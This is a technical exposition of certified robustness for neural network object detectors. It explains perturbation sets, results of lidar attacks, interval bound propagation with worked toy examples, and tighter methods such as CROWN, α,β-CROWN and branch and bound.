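# Certified Robustness of Neural Network Object Detectors by Propagating Perturbation Bounds Through Hidden Layers

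## Object detectors, small perturbations and what a certificate says

An object detector is a program that takes sensor data, usually a camera image or a lidar scan, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as car or cyclist and a confidence score. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training fits the millions of constants in these steps to labelled examples. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use detectors to locate other road users. Like other neural networks, these detectors can give the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for another that looks the same to a person.

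Research on certified robustness tries to rule out such failures by proof. A certificate covers one input, such as a single camera frame, and a specified set of altered versions of it, called the perturbation set. It proves that the detector's output stays acceptable for every member of that set. Most methods bound how much the values can change at the input or at one of the network's hidden layers, and then work out layer by layer how much the output can change.

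### From pixels to boxes

A car's forward-facing camera captures a city street, with a cyclist riding ahead of the car and a van parked at the kerb. The image is 640 pixels wide and 640 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 1,228,800 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The early layers of the network, called the backbone, turn these numbers into features, which are new numbers that respond to patterns such as edges or, in deeper layers, something like a wheel. The features form a grid that keeps the rough layout of the image, with each cell covering a patch of the street. The last layers, called the head, turn each cell's features into scores and boxes. SSD, the widely used design that Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) set out to make more robust in *LipSSD*, has one head for classes and one for boxes, and both work on grids of several resolutions.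 In SSD and many similar detectors, each cell has a few template boxes, called anchors. The head outputs offsets that shift and stretch the anchors, instead of outputting a box's corners directly.

With a grid of 20 by 20 cells and three anchors per cell, the head would produce 1,200 candidate boxes for a street with two objects. The detector reduces these with two filters. The first removes every box with a score below the threshold τ_s. If τ_s is 0.25, four boxes might remain: three around the cyclist, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.40, and one around the van, with a score of 0.88. The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it strongly. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until every box has been kept or deleted. In this example, NMS keeps the 0.92 box and the van's box,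 and deletes the other two boxes around the cyclist.

A detector of this kind is single-stage, because the head handles the whole grid in one pass. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that probably contain objects, then classifies and refines each one. Lidar detectors can be either kind. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many lidar detectors sort these points into small cubes (voxels) or upright columns (pillars). The backbone and head then work in much the same way, except that the boxes are three-dimensional.

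Researchers judge whether a box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the cyclist is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, it drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. The IoU threshold τ is the lowest IoU that counts as a correct detection. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, τ is 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists and 0.7 for cars. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) uses the same values. A box that is off by 10 pixels therefore counts as correct for the cyclist, but would not for a car whose box had the same dimensions.

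NMS also uses IoU, but it compares two predicted boxes with each other and has its own threshold. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold to 0.45 and the score threshold to 0.25. Both filters can turn a small numerical change into a visible change in the output. If a box's score drops from 0.26 to 0.24, the score filter removes it. If the cyclist's two best boxes swap ranks, NMS may keep the one in the worse position.

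### Measuring a change to the input

The simplest perturbation set puts the same limit on every value in the image. If x is the original image and x′ an altered one, the set contains every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The number ε is the input radius. An ordinary camera stores brightness in 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, so one level equals 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 1/255, each of the 1,228,800 values in the street image can independently go up or down by up to one level, a change nobody would see. Liu and colleagues tested detectors of the YOLO family, another widely used single-stage design, at 1/255 and 2/255. They stopped there because a handful of samples was enough to find failures at larger radii.

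A Euclidean bound instead limits the total change, requiring the square root of the sum of all squared changes to be at most ε. Lébé and colleagues illustrate an attack with a Euclidean bound of 2 that makes a standard SSD detector miss objects it had found. That 2 is not comparable to a per-pixel radius, because each kind of bound allows changes that the other excludes. Raising every value in the street image by one grey level has a Euclidean length of about 4.35, which exceeds the bound, but the same bound would allow four values to change all the way from black to white.

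Other sets have a single parameter. The simplest brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so the altered images lie along a line, whereas the per-pixel bound describes a cube with more than a million dimensions. A certificate for brightness changes up to 0.1 therefore covers far fewer altered images than a per-pixel certificate at 0.1, even though the two look alike in a results table. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) certify detectors against changes in brightness and contrast and against motion blur. They also used their method to find an altered version of an airport runway image on which the IoU of a YOLOv3 detector's box fell from 0.89 to 0.11.

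Adversarial patches are a different threat, in which an attacker can set every pixel inside one region to any value. They have their own certified defences, such as *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022).

### Evidence from lidar detectors

Two recent studies measured how much altered input degrades detectors built for driving. Ordinary attacks search for the change that hurts a particular detector most, so when one succeeds it is hard to tell whether the detector was weak or the search unusually good. To avoid this problem, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari altered the input by fixed rules instead of a search. They tested six pretrained lidar detectors on the KITTI validation scenes, altering a quarter or half of the points on each object the detector had found.

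The recipes are ordered by level, starting with the untouched data at level 0. Level 1 moves randomly chosen points a short way in random directions. Level 2 moves randomly chosen points towards the centre of the object's box, and level 3 moves the outermost points towards it. Level 4 adds or drops points at random places on the object, and level 5 adds or drops them along its outline. The score is mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy measure that rises when a detector finds true objects, falls when it produces false boxes, and is averaged over the classes. With half the points altered, level 1 made little difference to mAP, level 2 reduced it to around 75% of its clean value, and level 5 reduced it to less than half.

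A person can still recognise the altered objects, but removing many of the points along a cyclist's outline is not a small perturbation in the sense of ε. The levels also differ in how far points move, not only in which direction. Level 1 caps each shift at 1% of the box's diagonal, about 5 centimetres for a car 4.5 metres long, while levels 2 and 3 let a point move as far as the centre of the box. The longer shifts may explain some of the drop between levels 1 and 2. Still, the experiment shows that crude changes, made with no knowledge of the network's inner workings, are enough to impair detection. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari suggest natural causes for some of these changes, such as fog that scatters extra points or a passing leaf that hides half a car.

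Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, instead used optimised attacks. They compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D on the nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets. Four of their five attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker can use the network's internals. Three of these shift, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence, and the fourth disturbs its internal features. The fifth attack was black-box, so the attacker could only observe outputs. The table gives the relative loss of average precision on nuScenes for two of the attacks; "road users" stands for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

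| Detector | Clean mAP | Cars, points shifted | Cars, points added | Road users, points shifted | Road users, points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 23.9% | 36.5% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 85.8% | 21.9% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 38.9% | 54.8% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 81.5% | 31.8% |

FocalFormer3D, the most accurate of the four detectors, loses four fifths of its precision on pedestrians and two-wheelers when the attack shifts points. A detector's age seems to matter less than how it encodes the points. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, which use voxels, are most vulnerable to shifted points, whereas the two pillar designs are more vulnerable to added points when detecting cars.

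The black-box attack typically reduced detection performance by less than 2.6%. That result covers only one attack, so it does not support Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. A different procedure may well do better. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also had no access to the networks' internals, and their recipes reduced mAP by a quarter to more than half. Both studies included PointPillars, but their datasets and the sizes of the changes differed, so the figures do not contradict each other.

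### The statement that a certificate proves

Write S(x) for the perturbation set around the street image x, g for the true box around the cyclist, and D(x′) for the detector's final list of boxes on an altered image x′, after the score threshold and NMS. A certificate that the cyclist does not disappear then reads:

for every x′ in S(x), there is a box b in D(x′) with class(b) = cyclist and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ.

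The words "for every" are the most demanding part of the statement. Even if one counts only images made of whole grey levels, a radius of 1/255 allows about three choices for each of 1,228,800 values, and the number of combinations has more than 580,000 digits. That is too many to test, so the proof has to cover the whole set at once. The words "there is a box" are more lenient. Different altered images may satisfy the condition through different candidate boxes, and the detector may also report a phantom box elsewhere on the road. For images with a single object, Brückner and colleagues use a stricter condition that requires exactly one box to remain, with the right class, a sufficient class score and a sufficient IoU.

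An accuracy score averages over many scenes, each tested only as recorded, so an mAP of 70.5 does not show how the detector behaves when any one frame changes slightly. Stability does not guarantee accuracy either, since a detector that outputs the same box whatever the camera sees would be perfectly stable and useless. Papers on certification therefore usually start from images that the detector already gets right and report how many of those they can certify.

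An attack searches for a counterexample to the "for every" statement. Finding one refutes the statement, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the search tests only part of the set. As the black-box result above shows, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the statement holds.

Other guarantees concern random noise. Liu and colleagues sample altered images from a chosen distribution and show, with 98% confidence, that the probability of a disappearance is at most 2%. Their method works on full-size YOLO networks, but the guarantee covers only that distribution. There could still be bad images that random noise would almost never produce but that an attacker could aim for or a sensor fault could produce repeatedly. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) gave an early certificate that covers every allowed perturbation. *Detection as Regression* calls a box "certifiably correct"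 if even the worst box within its proven coordinate limits overlaps the true one sufficiently.

### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Brückner and colleagues object that the probabilistic method of Liu and colleagues yields unsound certificates. The objection is correct under this definition, though Liu and colleagues do not claim a deterministic guarantee.

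A sound verifier's lower bound on a box's score may be too low but never too high. Suppose the lowest score of the cyclist's box across the whole perturbation set is 0.31, above the threshold τ_s = 0.25. The verifier usually cannot compute 0.31 exactly, so it computes a lower bound. If the bound is 0.27, this proves that the score stays above the threshold, and that part of the proof is done. If the bound is 0.18, there is no certificate, although the score never drops below the threshold. "Not certified" can therefore mean that the detector fails somewhere in the set, or only that the bound was too loose to tell.

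A complete verifier can in principle remove this ambiguity by splitting undecided cases into smaller ones until each has an answer, but it may run out of time. Exact verification is NP-complete even for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The running time of every known method for such problems grows extremely fast in the worst case. Brückner and colleagues therefore report timeouts separately from images proved robust or not robust. For an SSD detector and 50 runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, with a brightness radius of 0.1, their verifier proved 40 images robust and 10 not robust. At a radius of 0.5, it proved none robust and 47 not robust, and it timed out on the other three. Reporting only the number of certified images at that radius, 0 of 50, would not distinguish the three timeouts from the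 47 known failures.

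## Carrying intervals from one layer to the next

The simplest way to get a lower bound on the cyclist's score is interval propagation, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), which runs the network on intervals instead of numbers. Each pixel value starts as an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Each layer takes lower and upper bounds on its inputs and returns lower and upper bounds on its outputs. At the end, every candidate box has an interval for each of its coordinates and one for its score. The lower end of the score interval is the bound to compare with τ_s.

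### Affine layers

Most of the arithmetic in a detector is affine, meaning that a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant b.

y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Suppose each input zⱼ can lie anywhere between lⱼ and uⱼ. The output is largest when every product is as large as possible. For a positive weight, that happens at the upper bound uⱼ. For a negative weight, it happens at the lower bound lⱼ, because a negative weight turns a small input into a large product. The smallest output uses the opposite choices. Write wⱼ⁺ for the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ⁻ for the size of the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so that wⱼ = wⱼ⁺ − wⱼ⁻. Then

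lower bound of y = Σ (wⱼ⁺ lⱼ − wⱼ⁻ uⱼ) + b

upper bound of y = Σ (wⱼ⁺ uⱼ − wⱼ⁻ lⱼ) + b.

For y = 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 1, with z₁ in [0, 1] and z₂ in [1, 2], the lower bound is 0 − 6 + 1 = −5 and the upper bound is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. If the inputs can vary independently, y reaches both values, so the rule gives exact bounds for a single neuron.

The same rule has a second form, which describes each interval by its centre c and its radius r, half its width. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input, and the radius goes through with every weight replaced by its absolute value and without the constant:

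centre of y = Σ wⱼcⱼ + b,  radius of y = Σ |wⱼ| rⱼ.

In the example, the centres are 0.5 and 1.5 and both radii are 0.5. The output has centre 1 − 4.5 + 1 = −2.5 and radius 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which again gives the interval [−5, 0]. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, prefer this form for affine layers because it takes two matrix multiplications instead of four.

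### ReLU, convolution, normalisation, pooling and residual additions

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its output bounds are the ReLU of its input bounds. For example, [−0.2, 0.2] becomes [0, 0.2]. The same rule works for every increasing function, including the sigmoid, which turns a raw output into a score between 0 and 1, and the exponential, which many detectors use to compute a box's width and height. After a ReLU, the centre of the interval may no longer be the neuron's value on the original image. If the ReLU's input on the original image was 0, its output was also 0, but the centre of [0, 0.2] is 0.1.

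Convolution is an affine layer that applies a small grid of weights, called the kernel, at every position in the image. Interval propagation convolves the centres with the original kernel and the radii with the absolute values of its weights. A classic edge-detecting kernel has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Its weights add up to 0, so the output is 0 on a uniformly grey area, but their absolute values add up to 8. Changing each pixel by one grey level can therefore change the output by up to eight.

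Batch normalisation rescales each channel of features using a mean m and a variance v:

y = γ(z − m)/√(v + κ) + β,

where γ and β are learned constants and κ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In a finished detector m and v are constants too, so the layer is affine, with one weight per channel, and the bounds swap places if γ is negative. During training, however, m and v come from whichever images happen to share the batch, and then the output for one image depends on the others. A certificate therefore applies only to the detector with its stored values of m and v.

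Average pooling averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. Max pooling takes the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound, since a maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises. Equivalent formulas for the same operation can give different bounds. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, note that max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, which is useful for a verifier that handles only ReLUs. With x and y both in [0, 1], the direct rule gives [0, 1]. The rewritten formula gives [−1, 1] for the difference, [0, 1] after the ReLU and [0, 2] after the addition. Both results are correct, but the second is twice as wide because y appears twice in the formula and the arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated.

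Residual connections have the same problem. They add a block's input to its output, giving z + F(z), and the interval rule adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds. If z is in [0, 1] and F(z) = −z/2, the true result is z/2, which lies in [0, 0.5]. The intervals give [0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, treat copying a value as a separate operation, which shows where the information is lost. The pair (z, z) lies on a diagonal line, but interval analysis replaces that line with the square around it.

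### Why the bounds are sound

The proof that these bounds contain every reachable value is by induction over the network's operations, numbered so that each one uses only the input and the results of earlier ones. Let vₖ(x′) be the result of operation k on an altered image x′, and let Bₖ be the interval, or box of intervals, that the rules give for that operation. The claim is that vₖ(x′) lies in Bₖ for every x′ in the perturbation set S(x) and every k.

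The starting box contains every altered image by construction. If the claim holds for every operation before operation k, then the inputs to operation k lie in their boxes for every altered image x′. The rule for operation k is sound, meaning that if the inputs lie in their boxes, the output lies in Bₖ. So vₖ(x′) lies in Bₖ, and by induction the claim holds for every operation up to and including those that produce the scores and box coordinates.

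*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem covers networks built from a supported list of operations, with fixed weights and an input inside its declared box. It doesn't cover loops whose steps depend on the data. NMS is such a loop, since the scores decide which boxes it compares, so the interval computation normally stops at the raw output of the head.

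The induction has two premises, and each can fail in practice. One is that every operation has a sound rule. Several recent YOLO versions replace ReLU with SiLU, the function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which first falls and then rises. Applying the endpoint rule to [−3, 0] gives about [−0.14, 0], which is too narrow because the function falls to about −0.28 near z = −1.28. One such mistake invalidates everything computed after it. A sound rule for SiLU uses −0.28, the minimum rounded down, as the lower bound whenever the interval contains the point where the minimum occurs.

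The other premise is that the starting box contains every value that can occur. A per-pixel radius is already a box, but other perturbation sets need a box drawn around them. For example, the Euclidean bound of 2 from the SSD attack lets any single pixel value range from 0 to 1. The smallest box around that set therefore contains every possible image, and propagating intervals from it can prove nothing useful. The induction can also start at a hidden layer, but this requires showing that the box there contains all the features that real disturbances can produce.

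The proof applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round. Verifiers usually account for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the bounds sound because it can only enlarge the box. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues claim that their verifier DeepZ is sound under floating-point arithmetic. The detector itself also rounds, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounded result. George and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the hardware agrees with their mathematical model.

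### A stable detection that intervals cannot certify

A toy detector with two inputs and one candidate box is enough to show how a sound method can fail to prove something true. Its hidden neurons and score are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

s = h₂ − h₁.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hidden values are 0 and 1 and the score is 1. With ε = 0.1, both inputs range over [0.9, 1.1]. The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.2]. The sum minus 1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so h₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The score subtracts h₁, so its lower bound combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁:

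0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 ≤ s ≤ 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The score's true range is narrower, at [0.8, 1.2]. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the score simplifies to (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₁ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is also at least 0.8. With a score threshold of 0.65, the detector keeps the box for every permitted input, but the interval lower bound of 0.6 is below the threshold, so it cannot certify this.

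Each hidden interval is exact on its own, since h₁ can take every value in [0, 0.2] and h₂ every value in [0.8, 1.2]. But they can't take every combination of these values. For h₁ to be 0.2, x₁ must be 1.1 and x₂ must be 0.9, which makes h₂ 1.0. For h₂ to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.9, which makes h₁ 0. The reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) fill a triangle with half the area of the box, and the corner that produces the score of 0.6 lies outside it. Storing h₁ and h₂ as two separate intervals loses the information that they depend on the same inputs.

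For a general radius ε, as long as the ReLU in h₂ stays active, the interval lower bound is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. Intervals can certify this detection for any ε below 0.0875, although the detection is stable for any ε below 0.175. Linear relaxation and case splitting both give bounds tight enough to certify it at ε = 0.1.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei et al., 2018) gives a similar example with a small network that computes a steering angle for a drone. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder, in [4, 6], and its angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is their difference, x + 2y. The true output range is [6, 16], but interval propagation gives [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that the angle stays below 20. Both ReLUs stay active for all of these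 inputs, so intervals can lose precision even where the network is linear.

### How the loss grows with depth

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the loss as a formula for networks without ReLUs, where each layer just multiplies by a matrix W. The smallest box that contains all outputs has the radius

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,

while interval propagation, going layer by layer, gives

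|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, which prevents any cancellation. Without its ReLUs, the toy detector computes s = 2x₂ − 1. Raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, and the two effects cancel in the score. The true radius is therefore 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, but the layer-by-layer radius is 0.4 because it adds the two effects of x₁ instead of letting them cancel. For two layers without ReLUs, the radii agree only if, for each input and output, all paths between them with nonzero weight have the same sign.

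Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the smallest radius to the interval radius. It is 1 when the two radii are equal and 0.5 in this toy case. For two layers of random weights with 500 neurons between them, the ratio of the average radii is about 0.056. This ratio falls roughly as the inverse square root of the width, but exponentially with depth. For six such layers, with at least 500 neurons between each pair, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the interval box is more than 5,000 times too wide.

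Ordinary training does not appear to remove this looseness. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of a four-layer convolutional network for very small input boxes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Tightness was 0.001 after training on attacked images with a radius of 2/255. Networks trained directly on their interval bounds reached 0.80 at 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255, so the looseness depends heavily on the weights. George and colleagues tried to prove robustness in 30 cases for networks that classify handwritten digits. Intervals succeeded in none of them, while CROWN, a linear relaxation, succeeded in 6. A detector has many more layers than these classifiers, so without special training its score intervals would probably cover most of the range from 0 to 1, even at a radius of one grey level.

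Mirman and colleagues prove that interval analysis sometimes fails whatever weights the network has. They place points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, and ask for a network that keeps each label within a radius α of its point. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounding up, intervals cannot prove this for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. At α = 0.5, nine points are enough, although some one-hidden-layer networks do keep all the labels. For ReLU networks of any depth, three points are enough, but only if the proof must work for every radius up to the midpoint between neighbours, which is a severe condition. Images of different objects usually differ by much more than one or two grey levels per pixel, so the theorem has little bearing on the radii that people try to certify for detectors.

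Some of the loss is easy to avoid by merging two consecutive affine steps into one before taking any absolute values. Suppose two candidate boxes have raw scores 3h + 0.5 and 2h, with the shared feature h in [0, 1]. Bounding each score separately gives [0.5, 3.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so they don't determine which box ranks first. Merging the scoring step with the subtraction gives a difference of h + 0.5, which is always positive, so the first box always ranks first. Gowal and colleagues do this at the last layer of a classifier, bounding the difference between two class scores instead of each score alone.

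### Cost and origins

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. The amount doesn't depend on ε or on how many altered images the box contains. For the street image, a verifier can therefore bound all 1,200 candidates in roughly the time the detector takes for two frames. This speed also makes it practical to compute the bounds at every step of training.

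Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. Ramon Moore's 1966 book was the first to collect the known results on interval analysis, according to Alefeld's *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis*. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot described abstract interpretation, which analyses a computer program by running it on sets of possible values. Intervals are one kind of set, and other kinds keep more of the relations between variables but require more computation. For every kind, the analysis of the whole program is sound if the rule for each step is sound.

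In 2018 several groups began to analyse trained networks as programs with a simple structure. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues presented *AI2*, an analyser with rules for fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Wang and colleagues built ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, to check networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals to train image classifiers and obtained better certified results than earlier work using bounds that were tighter but slower to compute.

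More precise methods also use intervals. Liu, Strong and colleagues list several verifiers that need bounds on individual neurons before their main computation can start. CROWN, for example, uses these bounds to determine whether a ReLU's input can be negative, positive or both, and then selects straight lines that bound the ReLU's output.

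## Making the bounds tighter: linear relaxations, case splitting and training

At ε = 0.1, interval propagation proves only that the toy detector's score is at least 0.6, although the score never drops below 0.8. A tighter method has to track how h₁ and h₂ depend on their shared inputs. This is easy for affine layers, because an affine function of an affine function is also affine, but difficult for ReLUs.

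### Two straight lines around a ReLU

Suppose earlier bounds place the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it needs no approximation because it is linear on the whole perturbation set. An unstable neuron has l below 0 and u above 0, so its graph has a kink inside the range. Linear relaxation encloses this graph between two straight lines.

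The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope a from 0 to 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ az.

For positive z, az is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0, so the line never rises above the graph.

In the toy detector, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The upper line for h₁ therefore has slope 0.2/0.4 = 0.5:

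h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1.

The other neuron is stable, so h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 exactly. The score is h₂ − h₁, and its lower bound uses the upper line for h₁:

s ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.1.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where it equals 0.7. That is above the score threshold of 0.65, which proves that the detector keeps the box. The bound improves on 0.6 because writing the bound on h₁ in terms of the inputs cancels part of the x₁ term in h₂.

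The remaining gap comes from the line, which allows h₁ to be 0.1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where its true value is 0. For a general radius ε, the bound is 1 − 3ε. Linear relaxation can therefore certify this detection up to an ε of about 0.117. Intervals can certify it only up to 0.0875, while the detection remains stable up to 0.175.

### Substituting backwards through the layers

In a deep network, the substitution runs from the output back to the input. It starts with a box's score, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. One of the two lines replaces each unstable ReLU: the lower line if its output has a positive weight in the sum, and the upper line if the weight is negative. The input of each ReLU is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so inserting that function turns the expression into a weighted sum of those outputs. Repeating these two steps for every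 layer leaves an expression in the pixel values x′ᵢ of the altered image:

s ≥ g₁x′₁ + g₂x′₂ + … + gₙx′ₙ + h.

Each replacement can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality holds for every image in the perturbation set. With a per-pixel radius ε, its smallest value is

g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ + h − ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|),

where the xᵢ are the values of the original image. For a Euclidean bound, the square root of the sum of the squared gᵢ takes the place of the sum in brackets.

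Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced this method as CROWN in 2018, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019. Brückner and colleagues treat the two as the same method, back-substitution. It takes absolute values only once, after multiplying the layers together, so it gives exact ranges for networks without unstable ReLUs. Both ReLUs in Wang and colleagues' drone network are always active, so back-substitution finds the true output range of [6, 16], whereas interval bounds gave [0, 22].

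The extra precision takes more computing time. The two lines depend on the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and the tightest version of the method computes them with a separate back-substitution for each neuron, starting with the first layer. A neuron in the tenth layer needs a pass through nine earlier layers, and a convolutional layer can contain many thousands of neurons. Interval propagation needs only two runs of the network in total.

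### Choosing the slope of the lower line

The upper line is fixed, but the lower line's slope is a free choice that can matter a great deal. Suppose the toy detector has a second candidate box with the score 2h₁ + h₂. This time h₁ has a positive weight, so the bound uses the lower line:

2h₁ + h₂ ≥ (1 + 2a)x₁ + (1 − 2a)x₂ − 1.

With a = 1, the smallest value is 0.6, at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.1. With a = 0, it is 0.8, which is the true minimum.

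CROWN and DeepPoly normally choose the slope that minimises the area between the two lines, which is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. In this example the range is symmetric, so the good slope and the bad one give the same area. The area also doesn't depend on how the neuron affects the score. α-CROWN improves on this by treating the slopes as adjustable numbers and raising the final bound by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each slope a little in the direction that increases the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

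Better slopes do not help with the first box. Its score subtracts h₁, so its bound uses only the upper line and stays at 0.7.

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant k, usually 0.1, instead of replacing them with 0. Most verifiers target ordinary ReLUs, so Brückner and colleagues derived their own relaxations for LeakyReLU to minimise the error. The geometry is almost the same as for a ReLU. The upper line joins (l, kl) and (u, u), and the lower line can pass through the origin with any slope from k to 1. The area between the lines is smallest with slope 1 if u is larger than −l, and with slope k if u is smaller. For inputs in [−1, 3] and k = 0.1, the area is 1.8 with a slope of 1 and 5.4 with a slope of 0.1. A LeakyReLU is slightly easier to bound than a ReLU because it equals kz + (1 − k)ReLU(z), and only the second term needs a relaxation. With k =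 0.1, the lines are 10% closer together than for a ReLU.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can close the gap between 0.7 and 0.8 by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂, as the earlier calculation of the score's true range did. The ReLU is linear in both cases, with h₁ equal to x₁ − x₂ in one and 0 in the other, so neither case needs the upper line. Both cases give a lower bound of 0.8, which is exact.

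Branch and bound automates this reasoning. The verifier computes a lower bound on the score over the whole perturbation set and stops if the bound is above the threshold. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into cases with the neuron on and off, and bounds the score in each. It discards the cases it can prove and splits the others again. If it finds an input in the perturbation set with a score below the threshold, the statement is false. Once a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear there and a linear program can find the exact minimum, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

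A verifier has to use the condition that each split adds. For the second box, the score 2h₁ + h₂ becomes 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 in the case where x₁ is at least x₂. Over all permitted inputs this expression can drop to 0.6, at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.1, but that point lies outside the case. Without the condition, the bound after splitting would therefore be worse than the 0.8 obtained before. β-CROWN uses the condition by subtracting β(x₁ − x₂), with β at least 0. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the expression, so a lower bound on the result is also a valid lower bound on the score. With β = 1, the result is 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.8.

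The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these two techniques with branch and bound and runs them on graphics processors, so it can bound many cases at once. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, or more than a billion when k is 30. A verifier usually settles most cases long before it has fixed every neuron, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues shows why. It translates 3-SAT logic puzzles into verification queries. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. A puzzle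 with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. A verifier that settled all such queries quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does. Even so, four tools solved all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables, so the worst case doesn't reliably predict how long a particular query will take.

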